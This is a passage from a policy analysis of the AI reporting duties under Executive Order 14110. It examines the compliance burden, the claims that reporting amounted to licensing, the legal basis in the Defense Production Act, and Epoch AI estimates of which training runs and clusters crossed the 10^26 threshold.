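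Some of the feared workload came from unclear drafting. The Chamber asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already described. The draft applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests that continuing to run one would not count. Elsewhere in the notice, BIS wrote that a company with no changes could make a simple notification. But CCIA also found the wording unclear, and asked BIS to let companies just confirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating. BIS could have removed a good share of the hours, at no cost to the government, by answering that question.

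Security was a more serious worry than the cost of staff time, because a rival that obtained a developer's training plans might gain more from them than the developer would spend on reports. Under the proposed rule, companies would email their notices, and SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password arrives in the same inbox. It wanted BIS to collect less information and keep it in an isolated system. The problem would have been fairly easy to fix, and BIS had asked for advice on it.

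The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, raised a more basic objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), that training computation was a poor guide to risk. It agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry, but wanted thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines that the AI Safety Institute had published in July 2024.

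A performance threshold might well have picked out risky models more accurately, but it would probably have caused developers more trouble. A company might have had to train and test a model just to find out whether it had to report, and the government would have lost its advance notice.

The Center for Data Innovation also worried that having to track ownership and security could discourage people from contributing to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such projects may have many contributors in different countries, and it can be unclear who owns or possesses the result. BIS's thresholds did not reach small projects, for which this would be a fair concern. A run of 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, and the organisation paying for it would normally know who held the weights. BIS did count later adjustment of a model as training, but a volunteer who adapts an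 existing open model uses only a tiny fraction of the threshold amount of computation.

SIIA also worried about start-ups. BIS had already described all the companies above the thresholds as well-resourced. It certified that the rule would not have a significant effect on a substantial number of small entities, using a definition of a small business as one with annual revenue of up to $47 million. Revenue is a slightly odd test for AI, where a young company can raise large sums from investors before it earns much. Still, a start-up that could pay for a training run of this size could also pay someone to write the reports.

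Other commenters disagreed about whether there should be a rule at all. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for smaller government, called on BIS to withdraw the proposal, which it saw as red tape that would deter innovation and as a misuse of emergency powers. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, asked BIS in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* to expand the reports. He also proposed a register of chips and a confidential channel for workers to share information with the government. A final rule could have been heavier or lighter than the draft, which would have made it somewhat harder to plan for.

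Frontier developers, which had the most direct knowledge, said very little in public. None appears to have published its own comment on the rule, a count of the hours it spent on the January survey, or an account of a training run or release that the reporting delayed. Hugging Face (2024) did file a comment, but it hosts open models and is not a frontier developer. Developers may have preferred to let their trade groups speak for them, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to keep quiet. Even so, the Chamber had surveyed its members specifically about the burden, and SIIA and CCIA both drew on their industry's experience. They complained about staff time, deadlines and security, but none of them mentioned a delayed model, which would have been their best argument.

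## Whether reporting amounted to licensing

When the trade groups complained about hours and deadlines, they assumed that a developer could keep working while it filled in the forms. Other critics made the more serious charge that developers now needed the government's permission.

The strongest argument that reporting amounted to licensing is that it would make developers hesitate to release a model officials disliked, even if the order allowed it. Companies had to tell officials about a model before they had trained it, and later hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Officials said publicly that models ought to be safe before release. A company that refused to report risked prosecution, the duty had no end date, and the Commerce Department could change the thresholds. On this view, the government would also need only one more rule to start approving large training runs,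 because it would already have a list of them.

Much of this argument comes from *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the House Oversight Committee's record of a hearing that Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired on 21 March 2024. Mace objected that the emergency powers behind the order had no natural end. She thought that having to share critical data could scare off new developers or drive them abroad, and that the stored reports would give foreign spies a list of targets. Three of the four witnesses, all from think tanks that favour light regulation, broadly agreed with her: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, defended the order.

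Chatterjee and Bordelon (2024), in *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, described tech lobbyists, Republican senators and conservative activists already working against the reporting duties in the days before they took effect. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, told them the order clearly exceeded the president's authority. A year later, in the month Trump revoked the order, Mehra (2025), a law student at Yale, published the fullest legal version of the case, *Executive Orders on AI*, with the Mercatus Center. Mehra argued that the duties were unlawful and that they slowed American developers down.

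### The words the critics used

Few of these people used the word "licensing". Axios (2023) quoted Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". A press release from the Utah Attorney General, who led a February 2024 letter from 20 states, called the reporting system a "gatekeeping function". Mace also spoke of gatekeeping, and Huddleston told her that the order signalled a "seek permission first approach". In the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government’s private sector regulation* (2023), Thierer warned of "bureaucratic permission slips", but as a possible outcome.

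Nobody at the March hearing spoke of licensing, but in a footnote to his written statement, Thierer (2024) warns against creating a "burdensome licensing regime" in future. The footnote cites an article that he and Chilson wrote in June 2023, almost five months before Biden signed the order. Bullock and colleagues also use the word, to describe a national system for tracking and licensing frontier models that did not yet exist. They thought a robust version would almost certainly need new legislation.

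"Licensing by the back door" is still a fair summary of what critics feared, but it combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the law required permission. The second is that officials could withhold permission in practice by pressuring a company whose test results they had seen. The third is that the reports were a step toward an actual licensing law.

### Permission in law

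Section 4.2 gave officials nothing to approve or refuse. The critics who thought otherwise were mostly relying on mistaken accounts of the text.

The order left red-team testing to the developers, and the government's role was to publish guidance and receive the results. Huddleston (2024), however, told the committee in writing that developers of high-risk models had to submit to red-team tests run by the government. If that had been true, her conclusion would have been reasonable, since a company would have had to wait for the government's testers to finish.

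Mace said that companies had to share their secrets with the Commerce Department "on a daily basis". The order's phrase was "on an ongoing basis", and BIS sent one survey and then proposed quarterly notices. She also asked the witnesses whether developers should have to hand over all their test results, including any about politics or religion. Until NIST published its guidance, the order required results in four areas, which included neither subject. Mace was more accurate when she complained that companies had to notify the government of systems they were only considering. Intending to develop a model was enough to trigger the duty, but only if the model was above the thresholds.

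Under the order, a developer did not have to prove anything and could release a model even after a bad test result. This conflicts with Thierer's objection, in his statement, that the order treated new AI services as guilty until proven innocent.

Representative William Timmons asked whether a chief executive or board members could go to jail for failing to comply, and the witnesses could not tell him. The criminal penalty for wilful refusal made the reports compulsory, but it did not turn them into a licence. In the same way, people can go to prison for wilfully failing to file a tax return, but they do not need the tax office's approval to take a job.

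At the hearing where McMorris Rodgers made the charge, Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the government did not see the order as an approval process and that "it's really just an information gathering exercise". In written testimony for the same hearing, Khan (2023) described the reports as surveys of how developers built advanced models and kept them secure. Khan had an interest in making the duties sound mild, but the order's text supports him, and the claim that developers legally needed permission is wrong.

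### What companies had already promised

It is harder to judge whether officials held a veto in practice, partly because the order required only some of what frontier developers were doing for the government at the time. In July 2023, three months before the order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September.

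According to Commerce Department remarks from the week of the signing, companies had agreed under the commitments to red-team their models, reduce harmful capabilities and protect the models from unauthorised release, and the order added a duty to disclose what they had done. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text of the commitments, also commits companies to publishing a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

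| | Promised in 2023 | Required by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | Yes | No |
| Published reports on major new models | Yes | No |
| Test results sent to the government | In part, through the published reports | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | No, but developers had to describe it |
| Advance notice of training runs | No | Yes |
| Location and power of large clusters | No | Yes |

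Testing and security, the slow and expensive items, are in the first column. The order mostly added a requirement to report information that companies already had. A developer that spent six weeks red-teaming a model in 2024 was therefore probably keeping a promise or following its own policy, and those six weeks should not count as delay caused by the order.

This assumes that companies kept their promises. According to MLex, a news service that covers regulation, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that they had kept the commitment to publish test results with each major new system. All the original signatories except Inflection also gave MLex details of their safety testing. These accounts come from the companies and from an official who had helped run the policy, so they are not strong evidence that the testing was thorough, though they are better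 evidence that it happened.

The claim that the order did more in practice than its text required is probably most accurate when applied to the pressure to test that Heim and Koessler describe. But that pressure did not make developers wait for approval. Among prominent American developers, it would have mattered most for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was not among the 15 signatories of the White House's voluntary commitments. Even xAI joined similar international commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

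### Pressure without a legal power

Officials can sometimes delay a release that they have no legal power to block. Suppose an AI developer called Harrow tells BIS in November that its new model helps with one step in making a biological weapon. An official calls to say that the White House would be unhappy to see the model on sale in December. Harrow sells software to federal agencies and needs visas for its researchers, so it waits until February. The order would have caused this delay even though no rule required it, because the official would not have known to call without the report.

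Thierer raised this possibility at the March hearing, using its usual name, "jawboning". He said officials had in the past used information from companies to curb behaviour they disliked, or to intimidate people without due process. He and Chilson mainly worried that officials might pressure developers over their models' output on disputed subjects, but the same pressure would also work on release dates.

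Some officials' statements made it reasonable to worry that reporting amounted to licensing. In January 2024 Raimondo said that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it". Boak (2024), in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, quoted Buchanan as saying that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar". A company lawyer could reasonably have wondered what would happen to a model that fell short. BIS also seems to have asked developers in its survey about pausing development or deployment.

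In practice, though, there was no bar. Boak reported that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, so no official could have cited a score that a model had failed to reach. Buchanan also told Boak that the administration was not trying to "upend the apple cart". His remark about the bar is best read as a statement of what the administration wanted, which he had no legal means of enforcing.

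The reports were also badly timed for holding up a release. BIS does not seem to have collected regular updates after its January survey. Under the quarterly system it proposed, a developer that tested a model in early December and released it before Christmas would normally have reported the results the following February. Officials would have known about the training run much earlier and could have contacted the developer then, but they would not yet have had a bad test result to object to.

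### The tests that officials ran themselves

A separate programme is a better test of whether officials used early access to hold models back. On 29 August 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. In remarks that November, the Commerce Department described the testing as voluntary.

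The release dates do not suggest that early access gave the institute a veto, although one would expect to see a veto here, because the institute's staff could examine an unreleased model directly instead of reading a company's summary. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, two weeks after the announcement. It had given the institute early access to a research version. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, four weeks before the institute and its British counterpart published their joint findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, and the two institutes published their findings on 18 December.

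The companies clearly did not have to wait for the institutes to publish their findings before releasing a model. The institutes may well have shared those findings with them privately before release, since the agreements were meant partly to provide feedback, and a company might have delayed a model to act on it. But neither company appears to have reported such a delay, and there is no public sign that the institute asked for one.

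The length of access does not seem to be public either. The institutes described it only as limited. If Anthropic gave the American institute access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet only after the agreements were announced, the institute had at most 54 days before the release. Only days Anthropic spent waiting after finishing its own tests and launch preparations would count as delay, and there may have been none.

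This small sample covers two companies over less than five months. It would not reveal a friendly request to wait a few days, but a delay of several months would have been much harder to hide because investors, rivals and journalists follow these companies' releases closely.

One line in the November remarks gives the critics some support, because it presented voluntary testing as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation from government". A company could take that as a reassurance or as a mild threat. But OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the institute after Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 and his administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the order was not what kept them in the programme in 2025.

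### A first step towards a licensing law

The critics' forecast about later regulation was more plausible than their account of the law. A government that wanted to license frontier models would first need to know who was training them, and the order was meant to collect that information. Bullock and colleagues discuss a system that combines tracking and licensing, and the order would have provided much of the tracking.

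Mehra similarly infers from the order's design that the information was meant mainly to guide future regulation, because the duties covered only the most computation-heavy models and required reports on security and test results instead of production capacity. Huddleston also wrote that the order laid "the groundwork for likely regulation".

The most detailed account of how the order might have had the effect of licensing concerns voluntary guidance. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 products that the order demanded from federal agencies, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. He had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and warned companies not to ignore guidance just because it was voluntary. In cases about stolen data, he explained, the commission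 often cites best practices when it argues that a company's security was unfair to customers. Courts could likewise treat NIST's testing guidance as the standard of care, so a developer that skipped the recommended tests would be more likely to lose if someone harmed by its model sued.

Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force this way, which could lead a cautious developer to test for longer. Unlike under licensing, however, the developer decides when a model is ready and has to defend that decision to the government or a court only if something goes wrong.

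A true licensing system would have needed a new law, and Congress was not close to passing one. Raimondo called on legislators to act in a May 2024 interview (Boise State Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI*, 2024). Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the March hearing, complained that the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. Chatterjee and Bordelon had reported in January that Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee were slowing all AI regulation that came through it. Mehra counted more than 120 AI-related bills introduced in Congress by January 2025. The few that passed were mostly parts of larger packages, and promoted research instead of restricting developers.

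The order was also easy to undo. Thierer pointed out in another footnote to his testimony that a different president could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump had promised to repeal the order if he won, so by the autumn of 2024 a board deciding whether to build a data centre had to weigh the chance that reporting would grow into licensing against the chance that it would soon end.

No licensing rule for frontier developers followed while the order was in force. The closest equivalent came in 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress called this part of an emerging system of "de facto licensing". Those restrictions came about 17 months after the order was revoked and relied on a different body of law, so the order's reporting system was evidently not a necessary first step toward them.

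### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Many of the same critics argued that even the reporting duties were illegal. If they were right, complying still would not have taken developers any longer.

Chilson gave three reasons in his written testimony. First, the Defense Production Act exists to increase production for defence, and the order would discourage production by placing new burdens on the largest models. Second, the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. Third, the Act is an emergency power, and he argued that there was no emergency because the United States led the world in AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who worked on AI legislation with the Democratic leadership, also told Chatterjee and Bordelon that there was no national emergency on AI.

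The argument about emergencies is the weakest of these. Mehra, who also thought the order unlawful, quotes the Act as covering defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The government had also used the Act to gather information before. Chilson noted in his written testimony that section 705 is most commonly used for assessments of industry, and BIS had carried out one on American AI in 1994. Yet when Representative Tim Burchett asked at the hearing whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies, Chilson and Thierer said they knew of no earlier case.

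The kind of information required was new, and so was the open-ended duty to supply it. A lawyers' note on JD Supra called the reporting requirements a novel use of the Defense Production Act, which generally gives the government priority in contracts.

Mehra argues more carefully, accepting that section 705 is broadly worded but maintaining that every use of it must serve "national defense" as the Act defines it. That definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and critical infrastructure protection. Worries about fraud, bias or lost jobs fall outside it, and Mehra quotes passages of the order that mention them.

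Those passages, however, come from the order's general statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 has its own purpose, to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". BIS also later justified its proposed rule on conventional defence grounds. Mehra's objection therefore applies more strongly to the order's rhetoric than to the paragraphs that bound developers.

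Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress has given an agency a power of great economic or political significance unless the law says so clearly. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power stations. On economic significance, Mehra concedes that dollar figures are not readily available, but suggests that compliance could require specialised staff and delay products. If BIS's estimate of the hours the reports would take was even roughly right, a court would have struggled to find great economic significance in them. It might still have found political significance, because so many legislators were arguing about AI.

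The White House declined to tell Chatterjee and Bordelon why it had chosen the Act. Buchanan said at a public event that it had done so "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern". At the hearing, Turner Lee and Connolly argued that the president had to act because Congress would not. A president does not gain new powers when Congress does not act, so this is a poor legal defence, though it may be a good political one.

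The government probably had a sound case for its January survey, which looked much like the studies of industry that section 705 mentions. Permanent quarterly reports would have been harder to defend, particularly if officials had kept describing them as a way to make products safe for the public. Even Mehra thought that a president could lawfully make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, provided the order tied the demand to specific foreign threats and concrete defence needs. On that view, Biden could have kept part of the reporting system by redrafting the order.

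No court settled the question. Szabo had predicted "a swift rebuke from the courts" once someone challenged the order, and lobbyists had hinted that they would sue when the Commerce Department began to use its new authority. In June 2024 the Supreme Court made such a suit easier to win by ending *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But no company or trade group appears to have asked a judge to block the reports. The only lawsuit campaigners announced, in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024), sought government records about the decision to use the Act and did not challenge the order.

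The companies best placed to sue were those that had received the survey. Several had already promised to test their models and publish the results, and answering a questionnaire was cheaper than fighting the government in court. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with officials, which is the kind of caution the critics had in mind. But a company that had to wait for the Commerce Department's approval before releasing a finished model would have had a much stronger legal case and more reason to sue.

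## Which training runs and clusters were large enough to count

The order's reporting duty could slow only the companies it covered, and in September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks how much computation goes into AI models, suggest that no company released a model above 10^26 operations while the order was in force. At least one company, and probably two, trained such a model in that time and released it in the weeks after Trump revoked the order.

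### Estimating a run from outside

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. When a developer has disclosed the model's parameter count and the amount of training data, the most reliable method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six, the usual estimate of operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If more is known about the hardware than the model, outsiders can instead multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run.

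For many models neither method works, so Epoch AI estimates the training computation from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to computation for models where both are known, then uses that curve to estimate the computation for the others. When its researchers tested this method on models whose computation they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. In Epoch AI's wider database, *Data on AI Models*, a figure labeled "confident" may be too high or too low by a factor of three, and one labeled "speculative" by a factor of 30.

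The table shows the institute's estimates for leading models, with its own labels for their precision.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Low |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% | Low |
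| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | High |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34% | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low |

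Of the models released under the order, Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the most likely to have exceeded the reporting threshold, because it would be just over if its training compute was 2.2 times the estimate. But Google announced it in December 2023, before BIS asked anyone for a report.

The table leaves out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because test scores are a poor guide to the size of models that do much of their computing while answering. Elsewhere, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, which took 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and that turning it into a reasoning model took another 1 to 30 per cent of that computation. The top of both ranges gives a total of 6.5 × 10^25 operations, so o1, the most important technical advance while the order was in force, probably fell below the order's threshold. The government still saw o1 before release, through the AI Safety Institute's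 voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

### Grok-3 and GPT-4.5

xAI released Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names it as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations.

xAI trained Grok-3 while the order was in force. It used Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2 September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days and reach Grok-3's total in about 134. A run that began on 2 September would therefore have passed the threshold around 1 October and finished in mid-January. If xAI had waited until the order was revoked to start training, it would have needed 200,000 H100s running at almost full rated speed to finish by the release date,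 with no time left for testing.

xAI had to report its training plans once it intended to train Grok-3, regardless of when it released the model. It is less clear whether xAI did report them. BIS sent its survey in January 2024, months before xAI started building Colossus, and has not said whether xAI received it.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's GPT-4.5 crossed the order's threshold, because Epoch AI has published two accounts of its training that are difficult to reconcile. The figure in the table, 6.4 × 10^25 operations, appears to come from test scores. In a separate breakdown of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI works from the hardware instead, estimating that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations. Even the smallest cluster running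 for the shortest time would have crossed the threshold if the chips had averaged about a third of their rated speed.

The hardware estimate is better, because Epoch AI writes that it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and schedule than about the number of operations. An estimate based on test scores would also be too low if GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size, as many people thought it did. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the computation of GPT-4, the target was about 2.1 × 10^26 operations.

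OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, so it also came out after the revocation. In October 2024, the Commerce Department announced that developers had reported red-team results, although on these estimates nobody had yet released a model above the threshold. Developers may have sent results for smaller models, or for early versions of larger ones.

### When a cluster was big enough

The order set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second but did not specify a number format. H100s process 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. Reaching the threshold therefore took about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or about 50,500 using 8-bit numbers.

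A cluster exactly at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or about 29 days at 40 per cent of its rated speed. Over the 20 to 60 per cent range that Epoch AI uses, it would take between 19 and 58 days. The largest training runs last around 100 days, long enough for a threshold cluster running at 40 per cent to complete about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, three and a half times the threshold for models. About 29,000 H100s, less than a third of the number in a reportable cluster at 16 bits, would complete 10^26 operations in the same time, also at 40 per cent.

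Very few American clusters qualified before the revocation. At 16 bits, Colossus with 100,000 H100s had a top speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1 per cent short of the threshold. The chip count is a round number, so the true speed could easily have been above or below the threshold. About 1,000 more chips would have closed the gap, and xAI soon added far more. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days for building the site and another 92 for doubling it to 200,000 chips. If the second phase began as soon as the first ended, it finished in early December 2024. Epoch AI dates the doubled cluster to 17 February 2025, but xAI may have switched on the extra chips on a different date.

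The list is slightly longer if 8-bit operations are counted. Google's data centre at Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s on 11 August 2024, which would have been enough. The Arizona site that Epoch AI links to GPT-4.5 might have qualified earlier, in May. It may have had between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, and it would have needed more than 50,500. Microsoft, which owned the site, would then have had to report it. These figures are for whole data centres, however, and the order also required fast links between the machines. The comparison with H100s is also rougher for Google, because it uses chips of its own design.

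The order also applied to companies developing a cluster, so a report could have been due before any chips were running. There is little sign that this slowed xAI. The company writes that others had told it to expect the work to take 24 months. That claim may be self-promotional, but Epoch AI's dates also show Colossus operating at 100,000 chips by early September, and a four-month construction schedule left little time for waiting on officials.

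Tootoonchian said that the computing power for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to train it across several. The order's threshold for clusters counted only machines in a single data centre, so each of OpenAI's clusters may have been too small to report. But OpenAI seems to have split the run to get more chips than one site could offer, rather than to avoid reporting. The run itself was still reportable, because the threshold for models applied wherever the computing took place.

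### Whether developers stayed below the line

If developers had been trimming their runs to avoid reporting, the table should show models bunched just under 10^26 operations, but it doesn't. Most of the models released under the order used between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10^25, well under half of what they could have used without reporting, so the 10^26 threshold cannot explain why their developers stopped there.

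Estimates this rough could hide some bunching just below the threshold of 10^26 operations. GPT-4o, for example, would be at 8.4 × 10^25 if its estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2. The high-precision estimates are more useful here, and they put Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2 far below the threshold. xAI then increased its training compute from 3.0 × 10^25 operations to 4.6 × 10^26, more than four times the threshold, while the order was still in force, so it clearly chose not to stay below it.

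The largest training runs appear to have reached 10^26 operations roughly when the trend before the order implied they would. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, calculated in April 2024 that the top models would pass that threshold the same year if computation kept growing fourfold annually. No model above the threshold came out until February 2025, which gives some reason to suspect a slowdown, but much of this gap is the time between training a model and releasing it. If OpenAI used 70,000 H100s, the middle of Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 would have passed 10^26 about six weeks into its training run, in June or July 2024.

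Although both models came out within six weeks of the revocation, the companies would have gained very little by waiting for it. Their training plans had been reportable for months, and a delay could have spared them at most a report on red-team results. Five months between the end of training and release was also normal for OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March.

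That still leaves the many models well below the line, which two other causes explain better than reporting does.

One explanation is a shortage of chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that GPT-4 took around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. H100s are about three times as good, so roughly 8,000 of them could have done the same work, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 for a similar period. Few companies could have spared that many in early 2024, when they also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The explanation is weaker for the end of the year. Josh You of Epoch AI, explaining to Transformer why nobody had attempted a run of 10^27 operations, said that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A 10^27 run would have tied up at least 200,000 chips, but OpenAI had plenty for 10^26.

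By then, developers also had a cheaper way to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training so much more productive that tripling the computation spent on it improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training computation. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as an older-style model with $200 million of pre-training.

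Avoiding reporting is unlikely to have been an important motive. On those figures, a developer saved about $180 million by training a smaller model, around 100 times the highest of the previous estimates of a typical company's annual reporting cost. It would have had a strong reason to do so even without the order.

A better test is whether developers moved to larger runs in the months after the duty ended, and mostly they did not. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI wrote that September that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its computation, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth in mid-2025, at an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 operations. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, dates the first models that were both notably larger than GPT-4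 and otherwise fully up to date to late 2025, and suggests they were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Two things complicate this comparison. First, the Biden administration issued an export-control rule in its last days, the AI Diffusion Framework, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A cautious developer might have continued to take the threshold into account until May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Second, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that same month. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, about four times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The end of the reporting requirement might have led to such an increase. But the estimate is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and a fourfold increase over eleven months is close to the ordinary rate of growth.

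Neither Epoch AI nor Transformer mentions reporting duties as a reason for the pause. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Transformer drew heavily on Epoch AI's work. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) warn that rules with compute thresholds could make releasing models above those thresholds less attractive. However, they raise this as a reason their forecast might be too high, and they give no example of a developer that held back.

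Developers do not appear to have slowed down to avoid reporting. Training runs do not bunch just below the reporting threshold, two companies probably went well past it, and most of the others stayed below it even after the order was revoked. A company could still have trimmed an occasional run to stay under the threshold.

### How many models a longer-lived order would have covered

The order would have covered many more models if it had lasted. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. To estimate the largest training run in each future year, Epoch extended the trends in spending on the largest cluster, hardware performance per dollar and the length of training runs. It then assumed that the training compute of the year's other models, relative to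 the largest run, would follow the pattern seen since 2010, and counted the models above 10^26 operations.

The projection for early 2027 ranges widely, from about ten models if investment levels off to about 80 if it booms. Kumar and Manning used a different method, based on the total computation available for AI, and expected between 45 and 148 models by the end of 2028. Their median of 81 is almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2028, so their forecast is about a year slower.

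There seems to be no newer public count to check these against. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, writes that far fewer models exceed 10^26 operations than the 33 Epoch AI had found above 10^25 by June 2025, but gives no number. The largest known runs suggest that the projection may have been too high. It assumed growth of 4.6 times a year, which would put the largest run at about 4.5 × 10^27 operations 18 months after Grok-3. But a 2026 summary by Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26.

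Some large training runs may not be publicly known, since developers have become more secretive and no longer lack the hardware. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate it would pass 10^26 operations about every six days. A reporting duty would have shown officials the runs that outsiders can no longer count.

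The number of companies matters more to the burden on developers than the number of models. The 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, seven of them American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Even if all seven had moved up to 10^26, they would have been fewer than half of the 15 companies that BIS allowed for. If they had also trained all 20 models that Epoch AI's median projection adds during 2026, each would have had about three new models to report that year. That is more work than answering a single survey, but still a small task for a company that can afford three such training runs.

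Epoch AI's median projection implies that about 80 new models a year would have passed the threshold in 2028 and 2029. At that pace, the threshold would have reached companies well behind the frontier, for which the paperwork would be a larger share of costs. The Commerce Department could have avoided this by raising the threshold, which the order told it to review regularly. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. California and New York have since kept the fixed figure of 10^26 in their own laws on frontier models, but, as Rijo explains, both also use a revenue test of $500 million, which would spare a small company whose training runs had grown past the 2023 threshold.

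## Whether training sped up after the revocation

If Executive Order 14110 slowed developers, their training should have sped up after it was revoked on 20 January 2025. Comparing training speed before and after that date would test this, provided the data are precise enough and nothing else important changed at the same time.

### What ended and what survived

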